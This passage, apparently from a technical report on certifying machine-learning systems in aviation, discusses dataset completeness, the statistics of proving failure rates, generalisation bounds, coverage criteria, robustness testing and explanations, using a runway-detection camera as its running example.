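- Real images had no recorded distance, so the team used the time left until landing instead. The spread looked roughly similar to that of the synthetic distances.

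To be accurate, each label should identify the runway unambiguously. Cappi and colleagues recorded the runway's four corners and considered that automatic projection met this requirement directly.

The check was useful mainly because it revealed the shortage of close-up images. Its weak point is the assumption about the test set, because LARD's training and test sets both contained only airports with a single runway. Bougacha and colleagues point out that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They also report that LARD's way of sampling positions led to unrealistic landings. The errors they found in the runway database show that automatic labels also need to be checked for accuracy.

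LARD 2.0 corrected these points but had new problems. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 whose satellite pictures were too poor. They had planned roughly 30,000 images from each of five sources, but about a quarter were left out of the final dataset, for example because the aircraft was inside a mountain or the markings were smeared. There was good reason to discard those images, but mountainous airports and places with poor satellite coverage probably lost more than their share, and the system may have to land there. A team should therefore repeat its completeness check after cleaning the data. EASA lists errors from cleaning among those that applicants should look for.

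### What MLEAP tested

EASA was counting on the MLEAP research project for these methods. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project from May 2022 to May 2024. They reviewed more than 80 methods and tools for judging completeness and representativeness, chose about 20, and tried them on small public datasets before turning to three aviation cases. These were the drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, a camera system that finds damage on parked aircraft, and speech recognition for air traffic control. The results below come from the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024).

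| Method | What it examines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component plot | gaps and clusters in a two-dimensional picture of the data | usable on two aviation cases, hard to interpret |
| Graph-based search | combinations of values with too few examples | exhaustive, but best with few parameters and sensitive to the chosen minimum |
| Entropy | how varied the pixels are | coarse, but a good starting point |
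| Similarity between samples | distance between numerical summaries of the data | none of the four speech summaries captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, an open-source tool | outliers, near-copies and wrong labels | helpful for classification, but needs a mature model |
| Neuron coverage | which units of the network the data activate | flexible, but needs access to the network's inner workings |
| Feature-space measures | how evenly the classes fill the model's internal representation | largely worked on handwritten digits, much less on damage images |
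| Completeness ratios | missing values in tables | not tried on an aviation case |
| Risk-based review | experts' answers to questions about bias | easy to apply, but vague without experts |

The graph-based search makes it easier to see when many empty cells come from a single gap in the data. If no image shows a wet runway at night, a plain cell count over ten parameters gives 390,625 empty cells, while the search finds the one missing combination they all share.

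Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps two or three of them, so that engineers can plot the result. A complete and representative dataset is expected to fill the plot evenly, but an uneven plot doesn't prove that data are missing. The ACAS Xu dataset was known to be complete because it comes from lookup tables that cover the whole domain, yet its plot was heavily unbalanced, with more points for the sharper manoeuvres. Data may also be missing when the plot is even, because the gap may lie in a direction that the plot leaves out.

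The developers had enlarged the set of damage images through augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing images, such as rotated or cropped ones. The augmented set looked denser in the PCA plot, and the MLEAP Consortium took this as a sign of greater completeness. That is doubtful, because a copy next to an existing point makes the plot denser without adding a new condition. The neuron coverage results support this doubt, since they showed the same pattern with and without augmentation, and the consortium concluded that the model was not learning from the extra images.

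Cleanlab flagged 143 near-copies among 3,659 training images of dents, 15 among the validation images and 5 among the test images. These counts are for each set separately, so they don't show whether any test image has a near-copy in the training set, which would make the two sets less independent. The lightning-strike data consisted of only 28 training images, 6 validation images and 3 test images. On three images a model can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the test set was too small to check the project's target of 95%.

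*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's final report, states that hardly any tools exist for measuring completeness or representativeness, so the teams had to build indicators from more general measures. Every method gave fuzzy information that experts had to interpret, and none was good enough to use alone. To estimate either property objectively, a team would have to know the exact extent and distribution of what it wants to observe, and would then hardly need the estimate. The consortium considers classification reasonably well covered and other tasks, such as transcription, much less so. EASA had already reached a similar conclusion in Issue 2, which calls for several methods, chosen case by case, and usually extensive expert judgement.

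The MLEAP Consortium recommends basing the assessment on both the ODD and the trained model. The team uses the ODD to decide in advance what data to collect, then finds where the trained model is weak and improves the dataset accordingly. The second step is sensible, but developers should look for the weaknesses with the validation set or collect a fresh test set afterwards.

### Looking after a dataset

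A dataset that was good enough at approval can go out of date as airports repaint markings and build new taxiways, so timeliness is one of the DQRs. EASA wants applicants to have methods for detecting model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when real conditions no longer match the training data.

*JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) treats a dataset as having a life cycle, from acquisition through storage, preprocessing and augmentation to long-term maintenance. It comes from JARVIS, a European research project that developed digital assistants for the cockpit, air traffic control and airports between 2023 and 2026. The whitepaper's lessons are mostly about organisation: making someone responsible for the dataset, tracking versions, continuing to monitor for bias, and checking that the data are still valid for the operation. These lessons aren't specific to aircraft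 and don't settle how much data is enough, but without version control an applicant couldn't identify which data were used to produce the model on board.

### What synthetic images can fill in

Chigot and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling enough real images is too much work for a single company, especially when the training data must include rare conditions. Synthetic images take less work. Once Bougacha and colleagues had calibrated a source, rendering all its images took 15 to 40 hours on ordinary hardware, and labelling them took a few minutes. A team can also generate images for the exact combinations of conditions that the dataset lacks, such as a wet runway at dusk with 10° of bank.

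Even a large synthetic dataset may not include rare conditions. LARD 2.0 is still limited to good weather and daylight, although two of its five sources are flight simulators that can render clouds and darkness. Bougacha and colleagues kept this limit so that they could compare all five sources.

There is some evidence that training on synthetic images helps models perform better on real ones. In experiments by Lindén and colleagues, models trained first on synthetic images always did better than models trained only on real ones. Domain adaptation, in which a program alters synthetic images to look more like real photographs, generally did not help, so images that look more realistic to people aren't necessarily better training material. The experiments support adding synthetic images to real ones, but they don't show that synthetic images can replace real ones. Cappi and colleagues say that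 evaluating a model trained only on synthetic data needs a clear method, and that nobody has written one yet.

Using several sources reduces the risk that a detector learns the quirks of one rendering program. Bougacha and colleagues include training runs that leave out one of the five sources, which can reveal dependence on a single source. These runs can't reveal a flaw that all five share, for example if none of them models a dirty lens.

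Synthetic images are riskier in testing than in training. A test on real images has a good chance of exposing training spoiled by unrealistic images, but if the test images are unrealistic, the score is wrong and no later step corrects it. EASA therefore prefers test sets made of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate an existing accurate model, because the existing model can supply all the correct answers. A runway camera has no such model. If its makers want approval for night landings, they will need at least some real night approaches in the test set, or they will have to leave night out of the ODD.

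## How much can test results prove about failure rates?

Suppose a runway detector is allowed to fail on at most one approach in 10,000, and it completes a long series of test approaches without a failure. The result is convincing evidence that the detector meets this limit only if one that fails more often would probably have failed at least once in the same tests.

If the detector fails on an approach with probability p, it gets through n approaches in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the team needs a series so long that a detector exactly at the limit would complete it no more than one time in 20:

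```
(1 - p)^n <= 0.05
n >= ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)        about 3/p when p is small
```

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If the test plan allows for one failure, the one-in-10,000 limit takes about 47,000 approaches. Inspectors use the same rule when they check 300 labels and find no errors to show that fewer than 1% are wrong.

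Good detectors can easily fail this test too. A detector with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

Engineers at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, wrote *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* with a Stanford researcher. In 2023 Xwing's own airline made more than 400 flights a week with 35 small aircraft. If a detector had run in the background on every flight, without steering the aircraft, the airline would have needed about a year and a half to collect 30,000 approaches and 144,000 years to collect three billion.

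### What counts as a trial

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, and that the model stays the same throughout.

Single images are not independent trials. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 2,300 over the last three nautical miles of an approach at 140 knots, so 30,000 correct frames could come from just 13 approaches. The team has to count approaches rather than frames. Even approaches may not be independent, because ten aircraft that land at one airport on the same morning share the runway, the sun and the weather. In the worst case, all ten succeed or fail together, and the team would need 300,000 approaches to get 30,000 independent results.

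Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that any program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A team can reweight its results if it knows how often each condition occurs, but tests flown only in California provide little evidence of how the software would perform in Norway in January.

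Estimating a failure rate from test results also assumes that the model stays unchanged. A team that finds a failure will want to retrain, and retraining can alter every weight, so strictly speaking the old model's successes are not evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about ordinary code. A bad fix can do unlimited damage, and in their view only another long run without failures would restore confidence. With ordinary code, though, an engineer can at least see which lines changed.

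### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight control program that runs ten times a second. The program runs 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. If its probability of failing during the flight can be at most one in a billion, its probability of failing on each run can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, a tester would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies side by side for 114 years.

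Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut, which is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this on data from a real experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell below one in a thousand per input after six fixes. If the fitted trend held, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

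The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't show whether more reliable versions fail independently, because if they failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures.

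Littlewood and Strigini reached the same place from a different direction. They asked what a person with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours comes out as

```
t0 / (t0 + t)
```

so after 1,000 good hours the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Even odds of a billion more hours would take a billion good hours first. Anyone who wants to believe more than this has to bring the belief along, for instance from the quality of the development process. They found that source of confidence weak too. If a process has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

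For Butler and Finelli, this left two unappealing options: require less reliability or give up on measuring it. Aviation has largely chosen not to measure software reliability and relies on design assurance levels instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 does highly recommend probabilistic testing at its top safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

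Direct measurement is still possible for less severe failure conditions. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 300,000 hours annually. By the 3/p rule, that is just enough to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the ceiling for a major failure condition. The same fleet would need a century for a hazardous condition and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one. Level C is therefore roughly the highest level at which direct measurement is practical, which seems a better reason to cap the draft industry standard there than the committee's wish to gain experience first. Even so, few manufacturers have 100 aircraft flying with a system before it is approved.

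### What generalisation bounds add

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform on unseen data as it did on the data used to develop it. A generalisation bound is a formula that limits how much worse it can do. If such a bound were tight, developers could learn something about future errors from the training data alone, without using up a test set. One of the simplest is

```
error on new examples  <=  error on training examples
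                           + sqrt( (ln M + ln(1/d)) / (2n) )
```

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and d is the accepted risk that the statement is false (0.05 for 95% confidence). M is the number of different models that training could have produced. The formula includes M because training picks the model that fits the examples best, and the more candidates there are, the more likely one fits by luck.

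The toy height network has seven numbers. If the computer stores each in 8 bits, there are 2⁵⁶ possible networks, and ln M is about 39. With 100,000 examples, the last term is 0.014, so the error on new examples is at most 1.4 percentage points above the training error. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. With the same number of examples, the last term is 5.3, or 530 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the last term to one percentage point would take about 28 billion examples.

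Deep networks often do much better on new data than such a formula guarantees. The formula has to cover every model that training could have produced, including ones that memorise the examples, and it doesn't account for which kind training tends to find. Researchers have therefore replaced ln M with other measures, some based on the size of the weights. But the MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstood bounds among the common pitfalls, because some of these weight-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. This means a model that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data.

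Even a tight bound would depend on where the data came from. The toy network's 1.4% limit holds for new heights from the same range as its examples, but the formula doesn't cover the false alarms above that range.

Even 1.4% is 140 times the runway detector's limit of one failure in 10,000. If the team applies the formula to a finished model and a fresh test set, M is 1, but showing a margin of one in 10,000 would still take 150 million examples. The 3/p rule needs only 30,000 because it applies only when the test produces no failures, whereas the formula has to hold for any error rate.

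### How CoDANN and MLEAP used the bounds

EASA and Daedalean studied generalisation in two joint projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ended in March 2020 and used a landing guidance system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first project connected generalisation bounds to safety. After training, engineers evaluate the model on the test set, work out what performance they can guarantee and where the model fails, and pass both to the safety assessment. The assessment also takes credit for monitoring in flight and for filtering the model's outputs over time, so it doesn't rely on the guarantee alone.

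The second project examined the conditions under which such a guarantee holds. The model's performance has to be preserved when the model is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware, and the inputs in flight have to follow the distribution that engineers identified during development. Cima and colleagues also clarify a misleading statement in the first report about the test set. Developers may evaluate more than one model on it, but they have to control this carefully or they can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a team applies the 3/p rule to 20 unrelated models whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

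MLEAP then tried selected bounds, first on small models and datasets and then on its aviation cases. The bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to give some confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. They also behaved differently depending on the type of model, so the consortium was reluctant to draw general conclusions from any one method. In the drone collision avoidance case, two techniques for dealing with unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation.

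This result is a problem for camera-based systems, because image detectors are usually deep networks. The MLEAP Consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives each output a range that contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. These additions are sensible, but like the bounds, they depend on representative data.

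### A runway detector measured against its target

Xwing's paper, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, is useful because it takes a real detector through the whole argument and has a number to meet. In a simplified hazard analysis, the engineers classed a missed runway as a major failure condition, which gave the detector Level C and a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. They divided their data as follows:

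| Set | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | none | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

Xwing kept all the images from a landing in the same set, and proposed that a separate certification team hold the test data. It also deliberately trained on every runway the aircraft was expected to use, and called this "healthy" overfitting. LARD 2.0 kept the test airports out of training. Both choices can be right. Xwing's makes sense if the approval covers only the listed airports, but its test results would then provide little evidence about performance at other airports.

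On the validation set, the detector scored 0.99 out of 1 for placing the runway's corners and 0.89 for the box around it. These are average precision scores, which depend on both finding the runway and locating it accurately, and neither is a failure probability. The team reported no score for the test set. If each of the nine flights is one trial, even a perfect test score would show with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on fewer than 28% of approaches.

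So the engineers estimated the failure probability in simulation, with a method called Bayesian safety validation:

1. Describe the operating conditions by a few parameters and say how likely each value is. To keep the example simple, they used only the distance to the runway and the slope of the path.
2. Choose a combination of values, render the image, and record whether the detector fails.
3. Fit a cheap statistical model that predicts how likely a failure is at combinations nobody has tried.
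4. Use it to choose the most informative combination to try next, and repeat.
5. Average the predicted failures over all combinations, weighted by how likely each one is.

The study stopped after 33 rounds, earlier than necessary, to show what an applicant does when a detector misses its target. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. One remedy it suggested was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. The study said this would meet the limit but gave no new estimate. After so few rounds, a claim that strong would depend mostly on the fitted statistical model. The study also recommended repeating some of the simulated test points in real flights to check the simulator and the boundary between success and failure.

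### From images to approaches

Xwing's limit is per approach, but each simulated trial is one image at one position, and the paper has no conversion between the two. The conversion makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the detector misses the runway in 0.58% of images, and that an approach has 2,300 of them. If the misses are independent, Butler and Finelli's formula for turning failures per input into failures per flight applies:

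```
P(at least one miss) = 1 - (1 - 0.0058)^2300 = 0.999998
```

One missed frame hardly matters, though, if a tracking program fills the gap. The landing system may fail only after, say, four misses in a row. The table shows how often four misses in a row occur at the same error rate per frame.

| How the misses fall | At least one miss | Four misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | almost certain | about 1 in 380,000 approaches |
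| In bursts that last ten frames on average | 74% of approaches | 62% of approaches |
| On every frame of a few bad approaches | 0.58% of approaches | 0.58% of approaches |

The system would comfortably meet its limit if misses were independent, but it would fail on most approaches if they came in bursts. Bursts are the more realistic assumption because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Real misses would also be more common far from the runway, which is not reflected in the table. Scores on single images cannot distinguish these cases, so engineers have to test complete approaches, or at least measure how long the misses last.

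### Is measured performance the same as safety?

SAE International and EUROCAE equate the two in presenting the draft industry standard, and call their approach performance-based. Xwing's engineers similarly argue that certification does not require looking inside the network, because designs change too quickly to assess one by one and the performance of the whole system is what matters. They compare this to the way engineers qualify hardware.

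The comparison with hardware is the weakest part of this view, because a trained network doesn't wear out and fails on the same inputs every time. A detector might fail on every approach to one airport and work everywhere else. If one approach in 10,000 is to that airport, the detector exactly meets a limit of one failure per 10,000 approaches, yet an airline with a daily flight there would have a failure every day. The MLEAP Consortium raises this concern when it asks what 95% accuracy means and how the 5% of errors are distributed.

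Setting a limit for each condition helps, but testing 20 conditions against the original limit would take 600,000 approaches. The team could instead divide the permitted failures among the conditions. If fog occurs on 1% of approaches and is allowed half of all failures, the detector may fail on 0.5% of foggy approaches, which takes only 600 approaches without a failure to show. But everyone who lands in fog could then face 50 times the risk that the overall limit suggests. Whether that is acceptable is a safety decision that can't be made from statistics alone. The team also can't set a limit for a condition that isn't on its list.

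Another option is to allow the model a higher failure rate. Xwing's detector is one part of a system that also has satellite navigation, a radio landing aid and checks on the detector's output. If the other parts catch 99 of every 100 detector failures, the detector can fail on one approach in 100 and the whole system will still fail on no more than one in 10,000. The team could show that the detector meets its one-in-100 limit with 300 approaches in which it doesn't fail.

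It would then have to show that the other parts catch 99%, and the same problem undermined the voting programs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of approaches are hard, and two camera systems each fail on a random half of those and on no others. Each then fails on 0.5% of all approaches. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of approaches, but they both fail on 0.25%, which is a hundred times as often. Satellite navigation is a better check on a camera than a second camera is, because fog doesn't affect it.

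The committee's draft doesn't rely on test scores alone. It also sets objectives for the development process, intended to limit development errors and unintended behaviour. Xwing's engineers note that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient. It is unclear how much confidence the process can add when engineers can't trace the model's behaviour to requirements, so they need another way to find unintended behaviour.

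## What is unintended behaviour, and can testing reveal it?

People use "unintended behaviour" for three different problems. A runway detector can fail at its job, for example by missing a runway in clear daylight. It can respond to an input from outside the ODD, such as a night image when the ODD covers only daytime. Or it can do something that no requirement covers. Suppose the box it draws around the runway swings a few pixels left and right twice a second, always within the permitted error. If no requirement limits how far the box may move between frames, the detector meets its specification, but an autopilot that follows the box might rock the aircraft.

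An ordinary test score counts the missed runway. It leaves out the night image, and it gives the swinging box full marks.

An output's category can also change with the ODD. If the toy height network has to work up to 45,000 feet, its false alarm at 4,000 feet is a failure to perform its intended function. If the team limits the ODD to 2,000 feet, the alarm is a response to an input outside the ODD.

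### Absence or harmlessness?

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA defines unintended behaviour as unexpected operation "contrary to intended functionality". It is unclear whether the swinging box meets this definition, because nobody stated an intention that it contradicts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA instead counts a model's output as intended when the input is inside the ODD and unintended when it is outside. This is easier to apply, but it counts the swinging box and even the missed runway as intended.

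SAE and EUROCAE's statement of concerns speaks of "minimizing" unintended behaviours, which is a more modest aim than EASA's "absence". The Overarching Properties are different again. They came out of an FAA effort to find a short set of conditions that an applicant could argue from directly, without following a prescriptive standard such as DO-178C:

- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
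- Correctness: the system does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The missed runway violates correctness. The swinging box is primarily a problem of intent, because it reveals a gap in the description. It also violates innocuity if the rocking is unacceptable.

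Innocuity allows a system to contain things nobody asked for, as long as they are harmless. Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, sets a similar threshold in its description of a research project, where the tolerable risk from extra functionality depends on the assurance level. This is more realistic for a neural network than requiring that it have no unintended behaviour, which, taken literally, would rule out every network. For example, a detector will move its bounding box by a fraction of a pixel for every different arrangement of clouds, even though clouds are not in any requirement.

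A team can sometimes show that unintended behaviour is harmless without knowing what the behaviour is. If conventional software never lets the detector command more than 5° of bank, that limit holds whatever the network does. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Denney and Pai, likewise starts from how learned elements can contribute to hazards. For a runway detector, a team could list missing, misplaced and late bounding boxes and work out the effect of each on the landing. But if a misplaced box could cause an accident and nothing else would prevent it, the team still has to determine when the network will misplace the box.

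Innocuity also refers to a *part* of the implementation, and, as the toy network showed, a network may have no such part. This becomes a practical problem when developers start from a ready-made model, which may recognise hundreds of kinds of object. EASA wants the applicant to analyse and deactivate the functions that won't be used. Developers can easily remove the output for "car", but the units that respond to wheels and windscreens remain and can still influence the output for "runway".

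### How a detector picks up the wrong habit

In an invented example, a team films all its approaches from one type of aircraft in light winds, so the runway sits near the same spot in almost every image. (LARD's real images had a mild version of this, with runways somewhat towards the bottom right.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those images, and position helps with that as much as appearance does. The detector might end up computing something like

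```
score = appearance + position        (report a runway if score > 1)
```

| Image | Appearance | Position | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway in the usual place | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | runway reported, correct |
| Runway far to one side | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | nothing reported, wrong |
| Straight road in the usual place | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | runway reported, wrong |

In a crosswind, a pilot may have to point the nose 10° away from the runway. With the hypothetical camera used earlier, whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, this moves the runway about 350 pixels sideways in the image. LARD's ODD allows that much yaw, so the miss is a real failure. A test set from the same calm flights would contain almost no such images.

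Position is an accidental cue here: it goes along with the right answer in the data, but not reliably in operation. Engineers have to suspect such a cue before they can test for it or correct it. They can test for it by shifting each test image sideways and checking whether the detector still finds the runway. They can correct it by training on shifted images, which breaks the link between position and the right answer.

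Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour even when the data contains no misleading cue. The toy network's false alarms came from a weight that no training example had adjusted.

A model can also be unstable between examples that it gets right. EASA calls a model stable if small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output:

```
if |x' - x| < d   then   |f(x') - f(x)| < e
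```

Here x is the input, x' is a disturbed version of it, f is the model, and the applicant chooses the limits d and e. A stable model can still give wrong outputs. For example, a detector that always drew its box in the same place would be perfectly stable, even when the object was somewhere else.

### Substitutes for structural coverage

Structural coverage reveals little about a network, since a test or two can run all its code, so researchers have tried other measures. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

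The toy network has two inner units, and its score is 5 − a + 2b. With a threshold of zero, four tests give these results:

| Height | a | b | Score | Warning | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 0 | 0 | 5 | on | yes |
| 300 feet | 3 | 0 | 2 | on | yes |
| 1,000 feet | 10 | 0 | −5 | off | yes |
| 2,500 feet | 25 | 5 | −10 | off | yes |

The tests at 300 and 1,000 feet activate only neuron a, so neuron coverage is 50%. The low coverage is useful because it leads the tester to try heights above 2,000 feet, where the training data stopped. But the test at 2,500 feet passes and brings coverage to 100%, even though the network still gives a false alarm at 4,000 feet.

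Several later, stricter criteria extend MC/DC to neural networks, and *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* describes a tool, DeepConcolic, that works with them. One such criterion treats a unit as a condition and a unit in the next layer as a decision. The tests must include a pair between which the first unit switches on or off, the other units in its layer stay as they were, and the second unit changes sign.

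The four tests above also meet this criterion. Between 0 and 1,000 feet, a switches on, b stays off and the warning changes. Between 300 and 2,500 feet, b switches on, a stays on and the warning changes again. The criterion treats this second change as an effect of b, but b did not cause it. Without b, the score at 2,500 feet would have been −20, and the warning would have been off anyway. The criterion checks only whether a is on, so it does not account for the rise in a from 3 to 25.

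DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, divides the range of each unit's output into bands and requires a test in each. It takes the range from the training data, but b was always zero in the toy's training data. If the tester instead took the range from all heights up to 45,000 feet, b would run from 0 to 430. With ten equal bands, a test in any of the upper nine would reveal the false alarm. This works only because b varies with height, so the tester could have divided the heights into bands without looking at the network. In an image detector with millions of weights, most units don't correspond to anything an engineer could name.

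In experiments on larger networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified programs that search for inputs an image classifier gets wrong to also increase neuron coverage. They reported in 2020 that higher coverage went with fewer defects found, less natural images and tests biased towards certain answers. These results count against using coverage as a target for generating tests. They don't rule out treating a permanently inactive unit as a warning that data are missing, which was nearly the only use of coverage in the toy example.

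Nobody has settled what a coverage measure ought to find, either. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a set of NASA slides by Brat, mentions early NASA work on coverage for networks. It also lists two questions NASA had not yet worked on: what characterises a machine learning failure, and how to represent a fault. A programmer's typing error is a fault in a particular line, but until someone can say what a fault in a network looks like, it is hard to test whether a coverage measure finds such faults. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) warns that tools built for a network alone may not be effective on a system that combines learned and conventional parts, and calls for tools that test the whole system.

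### Counting conditions instead of units

EASA says that before calling verification complete, the applicant should check that tests cover all the requirements, that stability checks cover the whole ODD, and that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters. It presents these checks as support for confidence that there is no unintended behaviour.

A small example from NIST, the US standards institute, shows what counting pairs can reveal. It has four yes/no conditions and four tests. The condition names below are invented.

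| Test | Crosswind | Low sun | Wet runway | Hills behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four conditions form six pairs, each with four possible combinations, which makes 24 in total. The tests include 19 of them. In most pairs, each condition occurs both with and without the other, but low sun and a wet runway always occur together. If the detector fails on tests 2 and 4, nobody can tell whether low sun or the wet runway is responsible.

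The same count should be made on the training data, where a pattern like this can teach the model an accidental cue. If every runway in low sun is also wet, a detector can learn to rely on reflections and will then perform poorly on a dry evening. Pair coverage suits this task better than neuron coverage and takes little effort. It has the same limits here as it does for datasets, so the runway's position in the image would have to be an ODD parameter before this method could reveal the invented detector's unintended behaviour.

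### Disturbing the input

Robustness testing changes inputs that the model handles well. EASA asks for tests with the disturbances expected in normal operation, such as sensor noise, and for tests in adverse conditions, which include edge and corner cases, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model fail.

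The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes five levels at which an image can change. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Example for a runway camera |
|---|---|
| Pixel | electronic noise from the sensor |
| Domain | a different make of camera |
| Object | freshly repainted runway markings |
| Scene | a straight road beside the runway |
| Scenario | a gust turns the nose as the sun comes out |

The consortium considers that each level gives a different view of robustness and that teams may be able to link the levels to the ODD. A claim that the detector is robust therefore means little unless the applicant specifies what it is robust to. Testing the invented detector with noise would not reveal its reliance on position, because noise doesn't move the runway. The consortium also notes that other documents, such as ISO/IEC standards, may use the word "robustness" differently from EASA.

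Even at the pixel level, random and deliberate changes have very different effects. Take a score that adds up a million pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and let every pixel change by one step of brightness:

```
random directions:   0.001 * sqrt(1,000,000) = 1      (typical change in the score)
chosen directions:   0.001 * 1,000,000       = 1,000
```

The image changes by the same amount in both cases, and a person might not see either change. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so a model can pass any number of noise tests and still be a thousand times more sensitive to a change that does line up with them.

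It is debatable whether that matters for safety. Without an attacker, a disturbance practically never matches the weights exactly, so an adversarial failure proves that a bad input exists but not how often the aircraft will meet one. There are two main reasons to care. Real disturbances aren't random either, since rain streaks and dirt on a lens affect neighbouring pixels together, and attackers may exist. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing system warns the pilot of an object there.

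EASA suggests using optimisation programs to search for adversarial inputs, adding those inputs to the data and retraining. It regards formal methods as promising for this objective, but so far they seem limited to checking the neighbourhood of particular inputs. The retrained model should resist the attacks in its new training data. However, EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, and the team would then need a new one.

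Brat describes a more gradual way of moving beyond the training data. His NASA colleagues worked on recognising a path in images, where pictures from actual use would probably differ statistically from the training set. They built a series of test sets at increasing distance from the training data and watched where performance fell off. This gives an applicant an estimate of how much change the model tolerates, which a single score doesn't. The method still needs a measure of distance that reflects the changes that affect the model's performance. For example, an image with the runway 350 pixels off to one side may differ very little from the training images in overall brightness and colour.

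### Do explanations expose accidental cues?

EASA expects explanations of a model to help engineers detect leftover bias and support the claim that unintended behaviour is absent. An explanation may describe the model as a whole or a single output. For image models, a common kind is the saliency map, a heat map over the image that shows which pixels most influenced the output. If the map highlights the hills behind an airport instead of the runway, engineers have found that the model relies on an accidental cue.

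The invented detector would pass this check. Whenever it reports a runway correctly, the runway's pixels contribute most of the score, so the map highlights the runway. The rest of the score comes from the position of those pixels, and the map has no separate part of the image to highlight for position.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted false cues in image datasets, trained models that demonstrably relied on them, and tested whether several kinds of explanation would help a user notice this reliance. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what the cue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that highlight parts of the input also sometimes pointed to a false cue in models that did not use it.

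So a saliency map can help follow up a suspicion about the hills, but it is poor at revealing problems nobody suspects. Maps that show no problem should therefore carry little weight in a certification argument. EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, so explanations can't make up for weak evidence on data and performance.

### From finding the behaviour to containing it

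Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, who helped to develop DO-178C, published work in 2021 on detecting unintended behaviour in learned aircraft systems. In his 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, he explains that such behaviour may emerge from the data, and that an input unlike any in training can produce a new pattern of activations and a dangerous output.

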